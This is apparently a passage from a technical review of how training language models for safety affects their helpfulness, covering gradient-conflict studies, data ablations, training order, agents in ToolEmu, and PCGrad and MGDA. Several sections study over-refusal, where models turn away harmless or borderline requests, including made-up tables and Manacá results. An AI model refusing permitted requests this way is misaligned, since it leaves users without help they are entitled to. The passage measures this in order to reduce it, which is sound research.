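Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, measured both gradient conflict and the final trade-off in Janus-Pro, an open model that answers questions about images and also generates them. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients averaged −0.13. When they took a training step on image generation alone, the inner product of the gradients predicted the change in the loss on image understanding with a correlation of 0.84. The jointly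 trained model scored 0.8% to 5.7% lower than single-task models on five benchmarks.

The one-step formula therefore works in a real model, but a single joint setup can't show that conflict caused the lower scores. Testing that properly would take many runs with different amounts of conflict. The comparison may also be unfair, because on four of the benchmarks the jointly trained model's scores are identical to those the paper lists for the released Janus-Pro, so the models being compared may have had different training.

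### Sixty-three runs on coloured grids

Jiang, Luo and colleagues ran such a test in September 2026 (*Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*), with a model small enough to train on a laptop. It has 3.2 million parameters and works with 5×5 grids of coloured cells. In the generation task, it colours a grid from a description. In the understanding task, it answers questions about a grid, such as the colour of one cell. Both tasks use all of the model's parameters.

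The main experiment has 63 runs, one for each combination of seven ways to combine the two gradients, three data ratios and three random seeds. Another 12 runs tested an intervention, and 18 used a larger model. Jiang and colleagues evaluated each of the 93 runs at four points, giving 372 checkpoints, 252 of them from the main experiment. They measured conflict every 50 steps on a fixed probe batch with 32 examples of each task. A run's score is its average accuracy on the two tasks.

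The table gives the rank correlation between each of four measures of conflict and the final score across the 63 configurations. The last column gives the sign to expect if conflict does damage. Conflict magnitude is the average amount by which the cosine falls below zero across eight groups of parameters, counting positive cosines as zero.

| Measure | Conflict at step 200 | Conflict at the end | Sign if conflict does damage |
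|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine for the whole model | −0.146 | −0.321 | + |
| Share of parameter groups in conflict | +0.022 | +0.338 | − |
| Conflict magnitude | −0.198 | −0.009 | − |
| Share of the gradient that surgery would remove | +0.052 | +0.366 | − |

None of the early measures predicted the final score reliably. The abstract gives the whole-model cosine's correlation with the final score, 0.145, as the strongest, but conflict magnitude had a stronger one, −0.198, which the paper plots as its core finding. This error doesn't change the conclusion, because the 95% confidence interval for conflict magnitude (−0.463 to 0.079) includes zero.

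Jiang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.36 between the score and the cosine in the fifth of the model's six blocks, with an interval that excludes zero. But they measured both at the same time, so this isn't a forecast. The negative sign also means that runs with more conflict in that block tended to score higher.

A weak observed correlation in 63 runs doesn't rule out a moderate true one. By the usual approximation, a study of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.3 about a third of the time. The runs aren't fully independent either, since nine share each method, so the intervals are probably too narrow. Jiang and colleagues checked how reliably they had measured accuracy, but not how reliably they had measured conflict. If only a quarter of the variation in measured conflict were real, a true correlation of −0.4 would appear as −0.2.

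### Better scores with more conflict

The larger correlations at the end of training all link more conflict to better scores. They are −0.321 for the cosine, +0.338 for the share of groups in conflict and +0.366 for the share that surgery would remove. Jiang and colleagues describe these correlations as inconsistent in sign, but the one for the cosine is negative because a higher cosine means less conflict.

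Differences between the training methods may explain much of this:

| Method | Understanding | Generation | Final cosine | Groups in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 63.0% | 99.8% | 0.001 | 42% |
| Weights based on token counts | 62.2% | 60.7% | 0.000 | 54% |
| GradNorm | 63.3% | 99.6% | 0.002 | 51% |
| Gradient surgery | 64.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 | 64% |
| CAGrad | 63.6% | 99.9% | −0.003 | 71% |
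| MGDA | 38.9% | 100.0% | 0.123 | 21% |
| SOAP-style optimiser | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.002 | 39% |

CAGrad and MGDA also adjust the combined gradient. MGDA had the least conflict but did by far the worst on understanding. The SOAP-style optimiser, which rescales gradients in a more elaborate way than Adam, never learned to generate a grid. This was the worst failure in the experiment, but monitoring gradient conflict alone would have missed it because the conflict figures were similar to those of the plain sum.

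These failures also limit the test. Four of the seven methods have average scores between 0.814 and 0.820, so most of the variation comes from methods that failed for reasons that may have little to do with conflict. A better test of the assumption would compare runs that use the same method but differ in how much their data conflict.

### Suppressing the conflict

In a separate experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the conflict directly. At each training step, they removed a fraction α of the generation gradient's component along the understanding gradient. They tested α values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with three seeds each, and kept everything else unchanged.

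As suppression increased, conflict magnitude fell steadily to zero, but the average score stayed within a range of 0.005. Scores at a single suppression level typically varied more than that between seeds, by 0.028. The score was 0.002 lower with complete suppression than with none.

This is weak evidence that conflict is harmless, because there was hardly any conflict to remove. The cosine between the two gradients had a magnitude of only 0.005 at the start. If the cosine is −0.005, one weighted gradient must be more than 200 times as long as the other before a small joint step raises either loss. By the end of the plain-sum runs, the understanding gradient was only about 40 times as long as the generation gradient.

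The intervention shrank the cosine between the two gradients towards zero whether it was negative or positive, so it removed agreement as well as conflict. The loss of agreement could have cancelled out any benefit from removing conflict. Making the gradients perpendicular did little in this model, but that is weak evidence about what it would do in a model whose gradients strongly oppose each other.

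### Measures that did better

Early in training, the combined training loss was a better predictor of the final score than any measure of conflict. A quarter of the way through, its correlation with the final score was −0.424, and the interval excluded zero. By the end of training, the correlation was −0.926.

That is less reassuring about a hidden trade-off, because the loss and the score both combine the two tasks. A run that gained ten points on generation and lost ten on understanding would keep the same score. The audit also has no single-task models for comparison, so it can't show how much joint training hurt either task.

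Jiang and colleagues favour measures of what happens inside the model. The best was *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's internal features vary. Its correlation with the score was 0.702 across the 252 checkpoints, compared with −0.187 for conflict magnitude. But effective rank was measured at the same checkpoints as the score, so this isn't a forecast either. The correlation also pools early and late checkpoints, so anything that grows during training would tend to rise with the score.

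Among runs that had learned to generate grids, the best measure was how often the model correctly answered questions about grids it had drawn itself, with a correlation of 0.854. This is close to circular, because once a model draws nearly perfect grids, these questions are almost the same as the understanding test.

The ratio of the gradients' lengths had a correlation of −0.651 with the final score, but there was no correlation among runs that had learned generation. A high ratio mostly meant that the model was still failing at generation. The ratio measured early in training did not correlate with the final score.

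### Earlier evidence from image models

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, had already found that conflict during training did not predict performance on new data. They chose three target tasks from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, including one that required telling apart five kinds of fish. They trained each target task alongside different random sets of other CIFAR-100 tasks. They measured conflict as the cosine between the target task's gradient and the total gradient, averaged over 200 batches.

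Greater gradient conflict was associated with several signs of worse optimisation. For example, small changes to the parameters raised the loss more sharply, and the gradients of individual examples differed more in direction. But conflict had almost no correlation with accuracy on new images. For the fish task, the set of companion tasks with the most conflict gave the best accuracy.

Part of this may be due to the number of tasks combined, which ranged from 2 to 20. If all the gradients are perpendicular and equally long, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the total gradient when there are two tasks and 0.22 when there are twenty. Adding tasks therefore lowers the cosine, which looks like more conflict even if no two tasks oppose each other. The extra tasks may also teach the model something useful.

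Another experiment by Mueller and colleagues suggests that what a companion task teaches matters more. They split a set of clothing images in half and trained a network on both halves, with the second half as the companion task, labelled either correctly or at random. Correct labels improved accuracy on new images and random labels reduced it. The difference appeared early, when the training loss was still over a thousand times its final value, and it remained when they compared the runs at equal training loss. Language models are often fine-tuned only briefly, so their training loss may predict performance on new prompts better than it predicted these classifiers' accuracy on new images.

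Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tracked gradient conflict during training. In one experiment, they trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as glasses or grey hair, and counted the pairs of tasks whose gradients had a negative cosine. Models with frequent conflict early in training usually performed poorly. Later in training, conflicts became more common while the loss kept falling, and the number of conflicts predicted the final result poorly.

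The learning rate may explain the early warning, since Royer and colleagues varied it twentyfold in this experiment and too high a rate could both increase conflict and ruin the model. On a dataset of indoor scenes, changing the learning rate produced 27 times as much variance in the conflict rate as changing the network's width, even though larger networks tended to gain more from joint training. Measuring the conflict rate might similarly not have revealed that interference shrank in larger SmolLM2 reward models.

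### Why conflict can rise as a model improves

Gradients that cancel at a compromise must point in opposite directions, so conflict can rise simply because training is getting there. A model with two parameters shows how:

$$L_s=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(y-d)^2,\qquad L_h=\tfrac12x^2+\tfrac12(y+d)^2$$

Here $x$ measures how far the model is from a skill that both objectives need, such as understanding the request. The objectives disagree about $y$, and $d$ sets how strongly. With equal weights and a start at $y=0$, joint training leaves $y$ alone and shrinks $x$. Both losses equal $\tfrac12(x^2+d^2)$, and the cosine is

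$$\cos(g_s,g_h)=\frac{x^2-d^2}{x^2+d^2}$$

With $d=1$, the cosine starts at 0.98 when $x=10$ and falls towards −1 as $x$ approaches zero, while both losses fall at every step. A run that has reached $x=2$ has a cosine of +0.6 and a loss of 2.5 on each objective, compared with −0.6 and 0.625 for a run that has reached $x=0.5$. The run with more gradient conflict therefore has the lower loss on both objectives.

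The final cosine doesn't measure how much loss remains after the compromise. If $d$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the cosine still approaches −1, but each loss ends near 0.005 instead of 0.5. The case with $d=1$ might resemble a model that can barely tell a question about Python processes from a threat, and the case with $d=0.1$ one that usually can. The gradients' lengths differ by a factor of ten between the two cases, so it helps to record them along with the cosine. Even then, a model could have settled into a poor compromise when a better one existed elsewhere.

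This account fits the reinforcement learning runs in which safety and helpfulness gradients began to conflict late in training, under the two update rules that also earned higher rewards. It doesn't fully explain the grid experiment, where the final cosines were close to zero rather than −1. In that experiment, most methods nearly solved the generation task, and it had little gradient left.

Some of the conflict late in training may instead be noise. As the signal that two tasks share early in training shrinks, noise pushes the conflict rate towards one half. Repeating the measurement on independent batches would distinguish the two explanations.

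### Choosing which attention heads to train

The best evidence that gradient conflict is a useful guide in practice comes from Cai and colleagues, who used their map of attention heads to decide which parts of a model to leave untrained. They sorted the heads into four equal groups by conflict score, then trained one group at a time on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. In each cell, the first number is the average percentage accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the second is the average percentage success at resisting harmful prompts.

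| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the low-conflict heads preserved more general ability than training the high-conflict heads in all three models, by 5 to 18 points. This intervention was on real language models, and its effects were much larger than those of suppressing conflict in the grid model. The advantage over training randomly chosen heads is less clear, because the low-conflict heads did better on both general ability and safety only in Qwen. In Llama and Mistral, they kept more general ability than the random heads but gained less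 safety.

Cai and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the conflict score of a group of heads and the ability it lost per point of safety gained. Each correlation uses only four groups. With so few, chance alone would give a correlation at least as strong as 0.73, positive or negative, about 27% of the time.

Cai and colleagues found that neither part of the conflict score, gradient opposition or the head's sensitivity, predicted the trade-off well by itself. Their results therefore agree with the audit more than they first seem to. The angle between gradients predicted poorly alone, but it may be useful when combined with evidence of what each part of the model does.

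### What an audit for safety and helpfulness would need

The grid, photograph and face experiments did not train on safety or helpfulness, and the grid model is over a thousand times smaller than the models Cai and colleagues used. The same kind of audit could still work for language models, with some changes.

Testing whether gradient conflict predicts the final trade-off would require runs that use the same training method but differ in how much their data conflict. Researchers could vary the share of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, or the number of answer pairs with opposed safety and helpfulness labels. About 85 independent runs would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 194 would give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Training that many small models is plausible, since Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models with up to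 1.7 billion parameters.

Each training run needs separate scores for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless requests that resemble them, and general helpfulness, because an average would hide the trade-off. Comparing these scores with those of models trained on only one objective would show how much of any shortfall came from training on both.

Researchers would then measure gradient conflict early in training, on held-out prompts where the two aims are likely to clash, and repeat each measurement on independent batches to estimate its reliability. They should also record the safety and helpfulness losses separately. Losses take less compute to measure than gradients, so gradient conflict is worth tracking only if it improves on predictions made from the losses alone.

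Finally, the audit needs an experiment that starts with substantial conflict and removes only the part of each gradient that opposes the other objective's gradient. A control could remove an equally large part in a random direction, to check that any improvement comes from reducing conflict rather than from taking a smaller step.

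## Comparing finished models to find a hidden trade-off

A developer can look for a hidden trade-off without measuring gradients by changing one part of the training and comparing the finished models. This comparison captures the combined effect of every training step, but it reveals a trade-off only if the tests cover both safety and helpfulness and the developer scores them separately.

### Three scores instead of one

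These made-up numbers show how an average of the scores for harmful, borderline and ordinary requests can hide a fall in one of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 80% | 96% |
| Borderline harmless requests answered | 90% | 72% |
| Ordinary requests answered well | 70% | 74% |
| Average | 80% | 80.7% |

The average rises slightly, but the model now turns away 28% of borderline harmless requests instead of 10%.

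*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* combines safety and over-refusal into one score, their harmonic mean, and reports 92.1 and 90.7 for two versions of the model. The first version refused all 16 harmful test requests and 5 of 34 harmless ones. The second refused 14 harmful requests and 2 harmless ones. The combined scores are almost the same, even though a hospital and a children's website might well choose different versions.

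Separate scores also need enough test prompts. With 16 harmful requests, one answer changes the safety score by more than six percentage points. For their final comparison, the Manacá developers used 218 harmful requests and 184 harmless ones. The chosen model refused 97.2% of the harmful requests (95% confidence interval 94.1% to 98.7%) and 9.2% of the harmless ones (95% confidence interval 5.8% to 14.3%).

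The scoring can also go wrong. An automatic check flagged six of the 218 answers as failures to refuse, but the developers read them and found only one real failure. Most of the others were refusals in unexpected wording. On a separate test of answer quality, the AI judge declined to grade any answer to two of the six safety prompts, so the safety average covered only four. The project's earlier reports had not mentioned this.

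Training metrics can't replace tests of the model's own answers. In one of the project's DPO runs, the model learned to favour the refusal in almost every training pair, yet it refused none of the 16 held-out harmful requests. A model can favour a written refusal over a written alternative and still be likely to start its own answer by complying.

### Removing the safety data

The most direct way to measure how much safety data reduces a model's helpfulness is to repeat the training without it. While developing a family of open models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024, *Tülu 3*) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on demonstrations of many skills, then repeated the run without the safety demonstrations.

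The safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7. The average of the other eleven tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions, fell only from 57.1 to 56.5, and none of them changed by more than two points. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the safety data was "generally orthogonal" to the rest.

This is good evidence that the safety data did little harm to those eleven skills, but the other data may still have harmed safety. When Lambert and colleagues removed real user conversations instead, safety rose from 93.1 to 95.2, while chat quality on AlpacaEval fell from 12.4 to 7.5. Safety also rose slightly when they removed the mathematics data or the synthetic data for specific skills. These gains could mean that the removed data had mildly interfered with safety, or just that safety examples made up a larger share of what was left.

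The tests are also poor at detecting over-refusal. The safety score averages six benchmarks, and only two of them, XSTest and WildJailbreak, include harmless prompts. If a model refused an additional 20% of XSTest's safe prompts, its safety score would fall by 1.9 points and its average over all twelve tests by about 0.15. A model that refused every request would still score between 82 and 89 on safety, depending on how WildJailbreak weights its harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 85.5 for the finished 8B model.

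XSTest's combined accuracy limits how much over-refusal there can be. The 8B model with safety data scored 90.4%, or about 43 errors on 450 prompts. Even if every error was a refusal of a safe prompt, the model would have refused about 17% of the safe prompts. But Lambert and colleagues give only the six-benchmark average for the model without safety data, so the ablation can't show whether the safety data increased over-refusal. They do say that contrastive prompts, which are harmless but resemble prompts the model should refuse, helped prevent it.

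A clearer trade-off appears in the later stages of training. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned the model on demonstrations, then trained it with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows the 8B model's scores after each stage. Do-Anything-Now is a set of jailbreak prompts.

| Stage | All twelve tests | Safety | XSTest | Do-Anything-Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
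| Demonstrations | 60.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 88.3 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 87.2 | 92.4 | 69.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 85.5 | 93.3 | 62.0 |

The overall average rose by almost five points while the model's resistance to jailbreaks fell by 26, probably because the later stages rewarded other things. For DPO, GPT-4o rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, but not for harmlessness. Lambert and colleagues then chose the preference data mainly for its effect on average performance. Only XSTest improved among the six safety benchmarks. That would fit a model that refuses less of everything, but we can't confirm this from XSTest's combined score.

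The 70-billion-parameter model followed the same pattern, with its safety score falling from 94.4 to 88.3. In the 405-billion-parameter model, the score fell by only one point, from 87.7 to 86.7. The smaller drop could be an effect of size, but the largest model also started from a lower safety score.

The more recent Manacá report, from October 2026, scores over-refusal separately and compares the model before and after safety training. Refusals of harmful requests rose from about 1–3% to 97.2%, while general answer quality hardly changed, at 2.54 and 2.67 out of 10. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 27.8% to 22.2%, but these percentages fit a test of only 36 prompts, which would make the drop two prompts. The report has no over-refusal score from before safety training, but a model that refused so few harmful requests probably refused very few harmless ones.

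### Varying the mix

Comparing a model trained with the safety data to one trained without any gives only two data points. Training several models with different proportions of safety data can show how quickly performance on one objective falls as performance on the other improves.

Early evidence suggested that the trade-off depends on model size. When Bai and colleagues trained language models for both helpfulness and harmlessness in 2022, the smaller ones got worse at standard language tests, a loss they called an "alignment tax". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before this training on tests without worked examples in the prompt, and about as well on tests with them. Similarly, putting more weight on harmlessness reduced helpfulness much less in their large reward models than in their small ones.

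In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model in six languages on data containing 0%, about 15% or 100% safety examples. With the 15% mix, fine-tuning on preferred answers followed by DPO cut harmful answers by 54.7%. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers better than the starting model's on 71% of ordinary prompts. The researchers concluded that the trade-off between safety and general performance is "not necessarily an inherent characteristic" of language models.

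That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. Training improved both scores over a starting model that had seen none of this data, which could happen even if training for each objective limited the gain on the other. To measure any loss in helpfulness from the safety data, the win rate should be compared with that of the model trained without any. Even that comparison would be imperfect, because the general-only model trained on 60,000 examples and the mixed model on about 35,000, so they differed in more than the proportion of safety data. The evaluation also didn't test for over-refusal. Human raters judged 30.5% of the final model's answers to a sample of harmful prompts to be harmful, about twice the 14.4% that GPT-4 judged harmful, though both found a large improvement.

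*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found a more consistent trade-off. It combined safety demonstrations with each of three general datasets, and the mixes that improved safety most also reduced general ability most. Both effects were largest in the mix with LIMA, which has only about 1,000 examples, so the amount of general data may explain part of the pattern.

The researchers then compared fine-tuning every parameter with training only the small matrices that LoRA adds. Each cell below gives the percentage of WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded, then the score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. The mixed data had 4,000 safety examples and 12,000 general ones.

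| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 7.65 | 18.3 / 7.43 | 56.7 / 6.55 |
| All parameters, safety data only | 0.1 / 6.64 | 0.1 / 6.06 | 0.0 / 3.08 |
| All parameters, mixed data | 16.3 / 6.80 | 15.3 / 7.10 | 29.4 / 5.83 |
| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 / 7.64 | 0.5 / 7.31 | 7.2 / 6.20 |

In the two middle rows, more safety comes with worse conversation. LoRA does better than the mixed run on both measures in all three models, so the mixed models were not Pareto optimal on these measures. A trainer who varied only the mixing proportions would have mistaken a weakness of the training method for an unavoidable trade-off. However, the mixed run kept more knowledge in Llama and Mistral, with MMLU scores of 63.4% and 55.5%, compared with 53.5% and 53.4% for LoRA.

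The general data may have caused some of the damage. Qwen's score on a mathematics test fell from 71.2% to 61.4% after mixed training, although three quarters of the examples were general. Training on the general data alone would show whether the safety examples caused the drop.

Some of the apparent loss of ability was probably refusal. After training on safety data alone, Llama's MMLU accuracy was 9.3%. The questions have four options, so a model that had forgotten the answers and was guessing would score about 25%. The much lower score suggests that the model often failed to choose an option. The researchers also read answers from models trained this way and found that the models often refused harmless requests. They did not measure over-refusal, so it's unclear whether LoRA avoided it on borderline prompts.

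The Manacá developers measured that as they varied the mix. In six separate runs, they kept the refusals and helpful safety examples fixed and added enough general data to make up 10% to 60% of the total. The model trained with 10% general data refused 11 of 34 harmless test requests, and the one trained with 50% refused 2. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

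The model refused all 16 harmful requests with up to 30% general data, and 14 or 15 of them with more, a drop too small to separate from noise. Over-refusal also rose again at 60%, to 4 of 34 harmless requests, which could easily be chance. The developers recommend 40%, where the model refused 15 of 16 harmful requests and 3 of 34 harmless ones. The scan gives fair evidence that too little general data causes over-refusal, but it can't locate the best mix precisely, especially with only one run at each point.

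### Changing the order

Some developers train a model for safety and helpfulness in separate stages, so it can improve at one and get worse at the other even if no training batch combines the two. To detect this, they need to test both after each stage.

Bhandari and colleagues compared finished models trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. Helpfulness training, when it came second, lowered harmlessness accuracy by almost six points but raised helpfulness accuracy by nearly 20, so the average of the two rose by seven points.

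Training in the opposite order, with helpfulness first, left the model about two points worse on both aims. On PKU-SafeRLHF, starting with harmlessness also gave slightly better results on both. These differences are small and come from one run each on about 1,000 test pairs, so they are weak evidence that safety should come first. On HH-RLHF, neither order came close to the score a single-objective model reached on the aim it was trained for.

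An average can be misleading even for a single objective. In one PKU-SafeRLHF run, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23 during harmlessness training, while helpfulness accuracy fell by almost ten points. A minority of pairs with very large gains can raise the average margin even as the model gets more pairs wrong.

### Agents that act too soon

An AI agent can do damage by carrying out a reasonable request in the wrong way. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studies such mistakes with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model uses tools and another simulates their results.

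In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug but doesn't say how much larger. Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the record, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on safety, on helpfulness, or on one after the other. To measure how much safety survived later helpfulness training, Plaut compared three models:

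$$\text{Persistence}=\frac{\text{Safety}(S\text{ then }H)-\text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S)-\text{Safety}(H)}$$

Here $S$ stands for safety training and $H$ for helpfulness training. If the safety-only model scored 2.5, the helpfulness-only model 1.3, and the model trained for safety and then helpfulness 2.3, persistence would be (2.3 − 1.3)/(2.5 − 1.3), or 83%. The measured average was 84%. When helpfulness training came first, only 4% to 11% of its gains remained after safety training.

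Safety may be hard to remove once learned, but the same numbers would appear if safety training simply changed these agents much more than helpfulness training did. The effects of safety training would then outweigh those of helpfulness training, whichever came first. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was ineffective but doesn't rule it out.

Plaut compared each trained model with its starting point and found that, across all the training runs, agents that gained more safety lost more helpfulness. The relationship was linear, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 (a correlation of −0.88). Training on both aims at once gave a result on the same line. But OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored well on both, with 2.51 for safety and 2.60 for helpfulness from one of the two AI judges, so the tasks don't force this trade-off.

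The way Plaut built the joint dataset may explain why it didn't help. For joint training, Plaut averaged each attempt's safety and helpfulness scores and kept only pairs whose averages differed by at least 2. These are the typical scores for different kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing outright | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Completing the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 | 1.5–2 |
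| Trying unsafely and failing | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–1.5 |
| Asking the user to choose between clear options | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Gathering information, then acting safely | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The best possible average is 3, so the rejected attempt in a pair could average at most 1. Refusals and successful but unsafe completions therefore couldn't be the rejected attempt. The joint data could teach an agent that acting safely is better than failing dangerously, but it contained no direct evidence that acting safely is better than refusing or succeeding dangerously.

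The separate datasets did allow both comparisons, since a safe completion could be preferred to an unsafe one in the safety data and to a refusal in the helpfulness data. Adding the two DPO losses would have used both, with more than 21,000 pairs from each judge instead of 2,093 from one and 3,580 from the other. Plaut recognises the small joint dataset as a limitation and partly compensates by training on it for three passes. But more passes can't supply the missing comparisons, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a sum of the two losses would do.

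### Learning safety before post-training

Another option is to teach safety earlier. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the initial training on text and post-training. For each safety or general prompt, the model itself wrote a short document about the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences, followed by a chain of reasoning and an answer. A second model removed poor examples, and the first model then trained on the remaining 200 million or so tokens.

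For Qwen3-4B, this mid-training cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 34.1% to 6.6% and raised the average score on general tests from 47.6% to 73.1%. A model fresh from its initial training often can't answer questions properly, so almost any practice with questions and answers might improve both scores. It is therefore fairer to compare the models after ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuning used equal amounts of safety and general data, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time without mid-training and 5.5% with it, and the average general scores were 65.6% and 74.9%.

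Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on general data alone to test whether the safety gains last. The attack rates in the table are for models trained on their own reasoning.

| Model | Without mid-training: balanced / general data | With mid-training: balanced / general data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.2% / 26.3% | 8.9% / 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.8% / 13.6% | 5.5% / 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% / 11.6% | 3.4% / 5.1% |

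Mid-training kept the attack rate lower throughout, but it clearly reduced the *loss* of safety only in the smallest model. The evidence that it reduces this loss was stronger in reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues trained on general prompts alone instead of a mix of safety and general prompts, the final safety score was 13.2 points lower for the ordinary Qwen3-4B and 1.4 points lower for the mid-trained one.

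The main results leave out over-refusal, so they can hide a trade-off. When Zhao and colleagues used only unsafe prompts for mid-training, the attack rate fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and general performance dropped. This model would have looked best if judged only by its attack rate. The attack rate stayed high with no unsafe prompts, and they found the best balance at 25%.

### Better target answers

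If training on the same requests with better target answers makes a model both safer and more helpful, the original model was not Pareto optimal. At least part of its trade-off came from the answers it had learned to imitate or been rewarded for.

OpenAI's safe completions, whose reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, are the most prominent example. A model trained this way can give general information, leave out dangerous details and suggest a safe alternative instead of refusing outright. This matters most for dual-use requests, such as questions about chemistry or computer security, where refusing completely and complying completely can both be poor answers.

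The comparison of GPT-5 with o3 couldn't isolate the effect of this training, but Yuan and colleagues also compared it with refusal training in controlled experiments. Safe completions again improved safety, especially on dual-use requests, and made the models substantially more helpful. The remaining safety failures were also less severe.

These results are good evidence that part of the earlier trade-off was avoidable. But some of the gain in helpfulness may come from counting well-explained refusals as helpful, which lets a model score higher on harmful requests without providing anything the user asked for. Gains on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would be more convincing, because the model can answer those in full.

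Results from smaller projects are consistent with this. Between two versions of Manacá, the developers kept the share of general data at about 48% but increased the number of examples of safe, helpful answers from 145 to 280, partly by repeating examples about people in crisis. An earlier version had refused requests such as how to help a friend in crisis. The newer version refused 4 of 34 harmless requests, down from 8, and 15 of 16 harmful ones, up from 14. Both changes are improvements, but neither is large enough to rule out chance.

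Zhao and colleagues tested which parts of the written reasoning mattered. Leaving out the user's intent, the relevant knowledge or the possible consequences made the model less safe and less capable. Leaving out either the knowledge or the consequences lowered general performance by more than ten points. This suggests that explanations can help with both aims, though the experiment didn't include a model trained on the same prompts with refusals without explanations.

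An open version of the safe-completion experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could train two copies of a small model on the same prompts, one to answer harmful requests with flat refusals and the other with safe completions. They would then compare the copies on harmful answers, refusals of borderline harmless requests, and the quality of ordinary answers. If the copy trained on safe completions refused fewer borderline harmless requests and did no worse on the other two measures, training on flat refusals would be responsible for that part of the trade-off.

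## Methods that change the update when gradients conflict

Gradient methods compute the safety and helpfulness gradients separately at each training step, then combine them by a rule other than a fixed average. They leave the data and losses unchanged, whereas better training answers can remove a conflict before the gradients are computed. Most versions for language models build on PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad, three rules from multi-task learning, which trains one model on several tasks at once.

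### PCGrad

PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", is the gradient surgery that Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020. With two objectives, each step works as follows:

1. Compute $g_s$ and $g_h$ and take their inner product.
2. If it is zero or positive, add the gradients as usual.
3. If it is negative, subtract from each gradient its component along the other:

$$g_s'=g_s-\frac{g_s\cdot g_h}{\|g_h\|^2}\,g_h,\qquad g_h'=g_h-\frac{g_s\cdot g_h}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s$$

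4. Add the two altered gradients and pass the result to the optimiser.

The altered safety gradient is perpendicular to $g_h$, so a small step along it leaves the helpfulness loss unchanged. A small step along the altered helpfulness gradient likewise leaves the safety loss unchanged.

In the running example, the helpfulness gradient has length 5, the safety gradient has length 1 and their cosine is −0.3. Surgery turns $g_s$ into $g_s+0.06\,g_h$ and $g_h$ into $g_h+1.5\,g_s$. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the update is $0.53\,g_h+1.25\,g_s$. The safety loss falls by $0.455\eta$, whereas the plain average would have raised it by $0.25\eta$. The helpfulness loss falls by $11.375\eta$, slightly less than the $11.75\eta$ with the plain average.

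The part that PCGrad removes from the helpfulness gradient points directly against the safety gradient $g_s$, so subtracting it is the same as adding more $g_s$. In this example, the two coefficients add up to 1.78, and the safety coefficient is 70% of that. PCGrad therefore takes the same step as ordinary weighting with about 0.70 on safety and a learning rate 1.78 times as large.

This is true of any two gradients. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling each loss by a factor that can change at every step. With gradients of lengths 5 and 1, the weight on safety is 0.50 when the cosine is zero or positive, 0.60 when it is −0.1 and 0.70 when it is −0.3. (At −0.1 the plain average was already lowering both losses, so PCGrad also acts where nothing was getting worse.)

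### MGDA and CAGrad

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) chooses the weights afresh at each step. It looks for non-negative weights, adding up to one, that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If the shortest sum is zero, the point is Pareto-critical and training stops. Otherwise a small step against the sum improves every objective. With two objectives, the weight on safety is

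$$\alpha_s=\frac{g_h\cdot(g_h-g_s)}{\|g_s-g_h\|^2}$$
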